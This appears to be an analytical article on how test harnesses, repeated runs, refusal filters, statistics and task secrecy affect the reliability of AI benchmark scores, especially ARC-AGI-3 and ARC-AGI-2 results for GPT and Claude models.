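After every action, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, the hidden text the model writes before replying. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. Each screen is a grid of 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most about 42 screens, and some games take hundreds of moves.

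OpenAI kept the reasoning from turn to turn and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes a conversation when it grows too long. Sol then scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it isn't clear which setting mattered more.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its official score. But it used the same model and the same games in both runs, and its explanation is plausible, because a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly.

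The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games, which are harder. In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the new settings had improved both scores in the same proportion, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, well below Opus 5. The improvement may not have been proportional, but the claim that Sol had overtaken Opus 5 needed a test of both models on the same games.

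### Which of the earlier failures came from the harness?

OpenAI didn't rerun GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so its experiment can't directly correct ARC Prize's account of those models' failures, but it makes some parts of that account more doubtful than others.

GPT-5.5's habit of starting over is the problem most likely to be caused by the harness. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out again what kind of game it is playing, and may well reach a different answer each time. ARC Prize had attributed the restarts to the model's difficulty condensing what it saw into a theory.

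Opus 4.7's mistake in ka59 looks more like the model's own, because it remembered its theory of the click, carried it into the next level and kept using it when it stopped working. The harness may still have contributed, because when a model's notes keep its conclusions but not the reasoning behind them, it is harder to tell that a conclusion was only a guess. The failure to combine rotating with dipping happened within six moves, long before the record could have overflowed, so the cut-off can't explain how it began.

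The harness may have affected the two companies' models differently. According to The Decoder, people disputed whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it had, the amount of earlier reasoning each model had access to could partly explain why GPT-5.5 struggled to settle on an approach while Opus 4.7 stuck to one. Rerunning both models on the same public games with their earlier reasoning kept would answer most of these questions.

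### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize then ran its own test of the effect on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the context management provided by the model's developer, which for Astra means keeping the hidden reasoning between turns and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six levels of reasoning effort. The costs below are averages over the 55 games.

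| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost per game, Standard | Cost per game, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $342 a game for the 99.9% run, compared with $475 for the 62.7% run. (ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.)

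In the Standard column, Astra unexpectedly did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which supports OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning switched off, a model has to work in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. With low effort, it probably does some of that work in the hidden text, which the harness discards. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation for the gap, and one run at each setting isn't enough to confirm it.

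ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface. The interface provides all the information needed to solve a game, but the model must decide what to write down, so the Standard score partly measures note-taking. Astra used its own compact notation, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to the machinery in one game.

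Many accounts of the launch ignored the difference between test harnesses. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is an eightfold increase rather than a nearly thirteenfold one. Newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, have since come out, so 62.7% may no longer be the best Standard score.

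Using the same interface for every model can still handicap some more than others. A model trained to rely on its hidden reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning than a model that usually writes its plans in its replies. The interface has also changed over time. ARC Prize's post *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports a score of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, links to a new default prompt that explicitly invites models to carry context forward. Scores from before and after that change are not strictly comparable, though a new prompt alone is unlikely to explain much of a rise from 1.5% to 62.7%.

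The squared formula has less influence on scores this high. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people before solving a game. Most of the points Astra lost in the Standard harness were probably on levels it never finished.

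### A hand-made harness for Claude Opus 4.6

One reason ARC Prize distrusts harnesses is that they can help a model greatly on one game and not at all on another. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on all the public games, most of which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but the model scored 0% on the game BP35 with or without it.

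ARC Prize concludes that a harness's success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. TR87 and BP35 are weak evidence for that, because neither is among the three games the researchers had worked from. Unless they knew TR87 from somewhere else, their harness succeeded on one new game (TR87) and failed on another (BP35). Two games are too few to show how often either happens, but they do show that a special harness's score on one game doesn't predict its score on another.

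The 97.1% score shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send moves through the same interface, so neither step made TR87 impossible for it. When it originally scored zero, it lacked a strategy or a way of keeping track of the game, which the harness supplied. The model may have been unable to solve BP35 for a different reason.

Later harnesses did better across many games. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, reports 96.15% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, compared with 38.3% using OpenAI's two settings. Claude Opus 5 reportedly scored 99.95% with Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents. Both figures come from the software's own developers, and high scores on the public games are easy to produce artificially. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's official leaderboard excludes public-set scores.

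### Should a general model need a special harness?

François Chollet argues that it should not. An ordinary person can work out one of these games without instructions, practice or tools, and a system with general intelligence should be able to do the same. If engineers have to build something around the model for each new kind of task, part of the intelligence in the result is theirs. On this view, a harness that raises the score hides the gap that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

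OpenAI argues that no test measures a model on its own, because someone has to choose what the model remembers, how the prompt is worded and when the record is cut. OpenAI trained Sol to keep its reasoning and deploys it that way in its products, so a test that discards the reasoning measures a version of the model that OpenAI's customers would not normally use.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. In reply to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every user of a company's interface. He granted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers it acceptable if the settings and the cost are reported. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels each.

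His comparison with people also supports OpenAI's position. The human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so letting a model keep its reasoning brings the two conditions closer together, and it gives the model no information about the games. The Duke harness is harder to defend on these grounds because its makers had studied some of the games first. Strands Agents falls between the two. It is a general agent loop with basic tools, but for this test it saved each board to a file and kept a log for Opus 5 to search with code, which the human testers could not do.

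Restricting the harness doesn't rule out preparation during training. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the benchmark's format had become public. ARC Prize credits the score to stronger reasoning. But Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, yet it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though Witness can't identify what Anthropic used. If so, even the most minimal harness would not have removed the effect of that training.

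## What would make a benchmark result reliable?

A reliable benchmark result requires several precautions, because each one addresses a different kind of error. Running a test ten times doesn't correct for leaked answers, and a secret test can still have a faulty answer key. Researchers have remedies for most of these problems but rarely apply all of them to the same benchmark.

### What benchmark designers usually leave out

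For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. They recorded how each benchmark's designers defined what they wanted to measure, chose the items, scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability or quality to be measured | 78.2% |
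| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Some of these figures make the benchmarks look better than they are. Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested ideas such as harmlessness, and an argument that the tasks were realistic was enough to count as evidence of validity.

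At least 27% of the benchmarks included items that the designers chose partly because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Such a contest uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The experts' judgements were only moderately consistent. When two of them reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it doesn't describe the tests AI companies now run on their own models.

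### Nine steps and what they cost

A testing procedure that dealt with the errors known so far would have nine steps.

| Step | Error it catches | Main cost | Who already does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the ability claimed | Treating a score as proof of something the test doesn't measure | Little money, but a narrower claim | Most designers in Bean and colleagues' review, often with a contested definition |
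| 2. Write items unlike any public examples | Memorized answers and practice on similar items | New designs, and loss of comparability with old scores | ARC Prize, with ARC-AGI-3 |
| 3. Audit items and graders | Wrong answer keys, unfair tests and lax scoring | Expert time (OpenAI used at least six engineers per coding problem) | OpenAI; Vendrow and colleagues |
| 4. Add altered versions and answer-in-prompt controls | Shortcuts, misreading and reversion to familiar problems | A checked answer and extra runs for every version | Romanou and colleagues for altered versions; apparently nobody for full controls on ARC-AGI-2 |
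| 5. Repeat runs | Lucky or unlucky single runs | Rises in proportion to the number of runs | Kelly and colleagues, with six runs per prompt |
| 6. Test people under the same conditions | Blaming models for items that people also fail | Fees of about $47,000 or more for ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize, in part |
| 7. Fix and publish the harness, cost and attempts | Gains from software, or from keeping the best attempt | Little money, but less freedom to adjust the test | ARC Prize |
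| 8. Examine stated rules or traces | Correct answers from wrong rules | Slow sorting by hand | Beger, Mitchell and colleagues; ARC Prize |
| 9. Report uncertainty | Rankings that reflect chance | Almost nothing | About one in six designers in the same review |

The fee in step 6 is based on the assumption that each of ARC-AGI-2's 407 human testers attended one session at the lowest rate of $115. It excludes bonuses, staff and premises.

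The audit should come before any model takes the test. OpenAI and Vendrow et al. both focused on items that models had failed, which is an efficient way to find unfair tests and wrong answer keys. But when an item wrongly accepts a bad answer, the model is marked correct, so an auditor who starts from the failures will probably miss it. Checking a random sample of all the items would also catch some of these errors.

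### The claim and the items

A benchmark score directly supports a modest claim, such as that the model solved 95% of 120 grid puzzles presented as text. The claim that the model has fluid intelligence needs much more evidence, and anyone making it should state in advance what result would count against it.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning benchmarks rank models differently from benchmarks for other abilities. They used 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of them for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each benchmark's designers said it measured, then compared the rankings of the models. Two reasoning benchmarks often agreed with each other no more closely than a reasoning benchmark agreed with one for another capability.

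The study shows that a good ranking on a "reasoning" benchmark is little evidence of skill at reasoning in particular. It doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to be better at almost everything. Similarly, among children aged 4 to 14, the taller ones also know more words, but height and vocabulary are still different things. Comparing models of similar overall strength would better test whether the benchmarks measure separate abilities.

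Testing models on new kinds of items can show how far a lead on one benchmark extends. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and Kimi K3 scored 60.4%. The Decoder reports that the two were statistically tied on Witness, the private set of interactive puzzles, where Opus 5 scored 43.4. Witness may require different skills, and a tie on a small test can hide a real difference. Even so, Opus 5's 30-point lead on ARC-AGI-2 did not carry over to this new set of puzzles.

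### Changing the puzzle or the evidence

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, November 2026) proposes using controlled changes to test whether a model's reasoning adapts. It distinguishes two kinds of adaptivity. Across-task adaptivity means applying or recombining a known idea in a new problem, and within-task adaptivity means revising a hypothesis when new evidence contradicts it.

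Task e3721c99, the puzzle with the gray shapes and the coloured legend, can illustrate across-task adaptivity. A researcher could make what Kim and Kim call a concept-preserving change by altering the legend's colours and moving the shapes, while keeping the rule that shapes match by their number of holes. The model's answer should differ only where the new colours and positions require it. A concept-changing version might match shapes by width instead, with new demonstration pairs showing the new rule. A model that still counted holes would be applying a familiar rule that no longer fits the puzzle.

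Kim and Kim write the relation they want to test as

ΔC ∼ ΔB

where ΔC is the change in the structure of the task, ΔB is the change in the model's behaviour, and ∼ means that the two correspond in a way that the evaluator has specified. It isn't a formula for calculating a score. Its purpose is to make the evaluator decide which parts of the answer should change and which should stay the same.

To test within-task adaptivity, a researcher could give a model demonstration pairs that fit two rules, one based on holes and one based on size. If the model chooses size, the researcher adds a pair that the size rule doesn't fit. A model that responds to the evidence should replace that part of its answer and keep the rest, such as the rule that unmatched shapes disappear. If it changes everything, it may just be guessing again.

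A model given enough attempts can succeed by guessing repeatedly, without learning from its mistakes. Kim and Kim therefore want evaluators to set and report a fixed limit on attempts and computation.

A control would help to separate revision from a lucky second guess. Researchers could give half of the models' wrong rules a pair that contradicts them, and the other half a pair that fits both rules. If 60% of the first half became correct and 25% of the second half did, the contradicting evidence would account for about 35 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

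Kim and Kim offer a proposal rather than an experiment, and they acknowledge that it can be hard to change one feature of a task without changing others. For example, replacing ARC's digits with symbols may also have changed how the text split into tokens. They also accept that different internal mechanisms could produce the same responses. A company could generate puzzles with both kinds of change and train a model on them, so the altered versions would have to stay private too.

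ARC Prize has released the package it used to analyze ARC-AGI-3 replays and reasoning traces, so other researchers can study models' stated reasoning in the same way. They can then make controlled changes to a task to test whether a model used the rule it stated. If the model writes that it matches shapes by their holes, a researcher can add a hole to one shape and see whether the shape's colour in the model's answer changes accordingly.

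### Attempts, refusals and changed prompts

ARC Prize runs each model only once, and cost is an obvious obstacle to running it more often. ARC Prize's policy limits spending to $10,000 a run, yet it put the cost of GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% score on ARC-AGI-3 at $26,000. Five runs at that price would cost $130,000.

Repeated runs can also inflate a score if the evaluator keeps only the best results. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games, then used Claude Fable 5 to rerun every game on which Opus had scored below 80. They kept the higher score for each game, which produced a result of 98.98%. They disclosed this rule and applied it consistently, so readers can allow for it, but the figure isn't comparable with one run of one model.

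Evaluators also have to decide how to count refusals. Fable 5 had filters for prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, explains that a flagged prompt led either to a refusal or an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The higher score measures the two models combined. The lower score mostly reflects the filters, which would matter a great deal to a biologist choosing a model, but it is a poor measure of whether Fable 5 knows the science.

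Even when a harness is published, changing it can make new scores hard to compare with old ones. After ARC Prize rewrote its default prompt for ARC-AGI-3, it decided not to retest the six models it had already scored because that would have cost about $40,000. Retesting one or two would have given a rough idea of the new prompt's effect at a fraction of the price.

The policy is also meant to give people and models the same procedure, so that neither has extra information. For ARC-AGI-2, that would require a group of people who work from digits, as the models do.

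### Standard errors and paired comparisons

If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far the score would typically be from the model's average on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a score of 95% on 120 tasks, it is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 120), or 2.0 percentage points. For 92.5%, it is 2.4 points.

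GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%. If they had taken separate random samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.0² + 2.4²), or 3.1 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.6 points in Sol's favour to 8.6 points in Astra's, so we can't tell from the scores alone which model is better at such puzzles.

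Both models took the same test, however, so treating the results as separate samples wastes information. An unusually hard set of tasks would lower both scores and leave the difference much the same. A paired comparison sets aside every task on which the two models had the same result and looks only at the rest. If one model alone solved b tasks and the other alone solved c, then

difference = (b − c) / n

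standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists whether Opus 5 solved each of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at two levels of reasoning effort, Max and High.

| | Solved at High | Failed at High |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at Max | 106 | 8 |
| Failed at Max | 3 | 3 |

Max solved 114 tasks and High solved 109, a difference of 4.2 points. Pairing the results by task reduces the standard error of that difference from 3.3 points to 2.7. Of the 11 tasks that only one setting solved, Max solved 8. If the two settings were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to go to either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 23% of the time. The paired data make it more likely that Max is better, but don't establish it.

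No such list is public for the hidden tasks, but the totals limit what a paired comparison of Astra and Sol could show. Astra solved three more tasks than Sol, so in the best case for Astra, it solved everything Sol did plus those three. If the two models were equally good, three tasks that only one of them solved would all favour the same model 25% of the time. Reaching the usual 5% threshold would take at least six such tasks, all in Astra's favour, so on 120 tasks a lead of less than five percentage points can never pass this test.

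Rankings at the top of the leaderboard therefore have little statistical support. In ARC Prize's *Results*, as of 20 November 2026, the eight highest ARC-AGI-2 scores range from 92.5% to 95.8% (GPT-6.2), a difference of four tasks.

The same arithmetic raises doubts about one of ARC Prize's safeguards. ARC Prize accepts an outside team's ARC-AGI-2 score only if the public and semi-private results are within three points of each other. If an honest system would solve 90% of tasks like those in either set, and each set were a random sample, chance alone would push the gap past three points about 45% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the designers matched the sets for difficulty. But Land's system, with a gap of 3.2 points, would narrowly break the rule. Opus 5 at Max, which scored 95.0% on the public tasks and 90.4% on the semi-private ones, would also break it if the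 rule applied to companies' models. Neither gap is good evidence of overfitting.

### More runs or more tasks

A single score varies for two reasons. Another set of tasks might suit the model better, and the model might answer the same tasks differently on another day. Repeating the test reduces only the second kind of variation. With k runs of n tasks,

standard error = √((B + W / k) / n)

where B is the variance between tasks in the model's chance of solving them, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Suppose that a model averages 95%, with B = 0.03 and W = 0.0175.

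| Test | Model answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 120 tasks, one run | 120 | 2.0 points |
| 120 tasks, five runs | 600 | 1.7 points |
| 600 tasks, one run | 600 | 0.9 points |

For the same number of answers, new tasks reduce uncertainty far more than repeated runs do, but somebody has to write each new task, check it and test it on people. Repeated runs are also the only way to find out whether a model solves the same task every time, which pass^k measures.

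### How many clean runs a low failure rate requires

A customer may care less about the difference between two models than about whether one of them ever makes a certain mistake. If a model fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

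(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 / n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. By this approximation, a model that solves all 120 tasks in a set could still have a failure rate of up to 2.5% on tasks of that kind. To claim a rate below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in those 3,000 runs raises the upper bound to about 0.16%. The evaluator would then need about 4,700 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

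Astra's best Standard run cost $475 a game, and at that rate 3,000 games of ARC-AGI-3 would cost about $1.4 million. Short text questions are far cheaper, so a strict bound is more practical for them.

The runs also have to match the claim. Asking one question 3,000 times puts an upper bound on the failure rate for that question only. Asking 3,000 different questions once each puts a bound on the average failure rate, but the model could still fail every time on a type of question that makes up less than 0.1% of the total. If the questions are all variations on ten templates, as in some tests of altered puzzles, 3,000 runs provide much less evidence than the formula assumes.

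### BenchRisk's scores for ARC-AGI

Statistics can't detect a leaked answer or a badly defined ability. To assess such problems systematically, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) read the documentation of 26 benchmarks for their paper *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They listed 57 failure modes, or ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it, and 196 measures that reduce the risk. Their scoring system is called BenchRisk.

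BenchRisk starts each failure mode with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and multiplies them to get its risk. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts testing on demand. McGregor and colleagues estimate that this cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, has no such restriction and earns no points for this failure mode. BenchRisk adds up the points in five categories and rescales each total to a maximum of 100.

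The scores for ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the benchmark, show the effect of keeping the tasks secret.

| Category | Main concern | Private tasks | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity | Loss of value over time | 52 | 9 |
| Correctness | Biased results | 76 | 69 |
| Comprehensiveness | Gaps in coverage | 44 | 44 |
| Consistency | Random variation | 62 | 62 |
| Intelligibility | Misunderstanding by users | 69 | 63 |
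| Average | | 61 | 49 |

The private version has the second-highest average score of the 26 benchmarks, behind AILuminate's 74. Longevity accounts for about three-quarters of the private version's advantage over the public one. Comprehensiveness, the lowest-scoring category for the private tasks, is a common weakness. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no safeguard against the risk that a task is defined too broadly to be covered properly.

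These numbers are expert estimates based on documents, and nobody measured how often the failures occur. When five of the researchers separately scored the BBQ benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. AILuminate also shares at least one author with BenchRisk. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly models had improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI tasks, but they consider seven benchmarks far too few to support a conclusion. BenchRisk is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking. A benchmark could also earn a high score by being secure and well documented without measuring reasoning.

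### Secret items and open checks

ARC-AGI's private tasks scored high on longevity because they are secret, but that also keeps other researchers from checking them. McGregor and colleagues point out that academic designers have strong reasons to publish their data so that others can repeat their experiments, and that most benchmarks score poorly on longevity as a result.

ARC Prize compromises by hiding some tasks but publishing its testing code and model settings. For the public tasks, it also publishes the models' outputs, costs and individual results. Three outside academics review this policy but not each result. One is Melanie Mitchell, whose studies found that models often solve ARC-style puzzles using unintended rules, so the panel isn't made up only of supporters.

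Outsiders still have to take some claims on trust. The policy states that the public ARC-AGI-3 games are harder than the semi-private ones, but the paper that introduced the benchmark says they are easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games, which suggests that the paper is right, but only someone with access to both sets can check properly.

The conflict became a practical problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. All users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, but ARC Prize requires every company whose models it tests to keep none of its data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

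Anthropic could have kept the prompts for 30 days without training on them or even looking at the puzzles. But ARC Prize uses the same semi-private tasks for every company's models. If one company trained on them, even by accident, its later scores would be suspect, and ARC Prize could not make the tasks secret again. ARC Prize's refusal protected future comparisons, but it left a leading model without an official score when customers were deciding whether to use it.

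ARC Prize did eventually test Fable 5 and now lists it at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. The entry gives the model's release date, 9 June, so it doesn't show when the tests took place. After GPT-5.6 came out in July, the newsletter writer Alberto discussed ARC-AGI-3 in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and still described Fable as awaiting testing.

The results page doesn't explain what made the tests possible. Since the policy still requires zero data retention from every company, Anthropic probably granted an exception. Confirming this in a sentence would let readers judge whether the semi-private set is as secure as before, without revealing anything about the puzzles.

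ARC Prize could publish more about the hidden tasks without revealing them. For any two models, it could report how many tasks both solved, how many neither solved, how many only the first solved and how many only the second solved. Those four numbers are enough for a paired comparison, and a competitor could learn much less from them than from a list of results for each task.

Checking the quality of the hidden tasks requires seeing some of them. An organiser could write a new set for each round of testing and publish it afterwards, so it would do little harm if a company kept the data. That would mean paying for new puzzles and new human testers every time. A cheaper option is to release a random third of the set each year and replace it. If outside auditors checked 40 of 120 tasks and found no faults, they could be fairly confident that no more than about seven of the other 80 were faulty.
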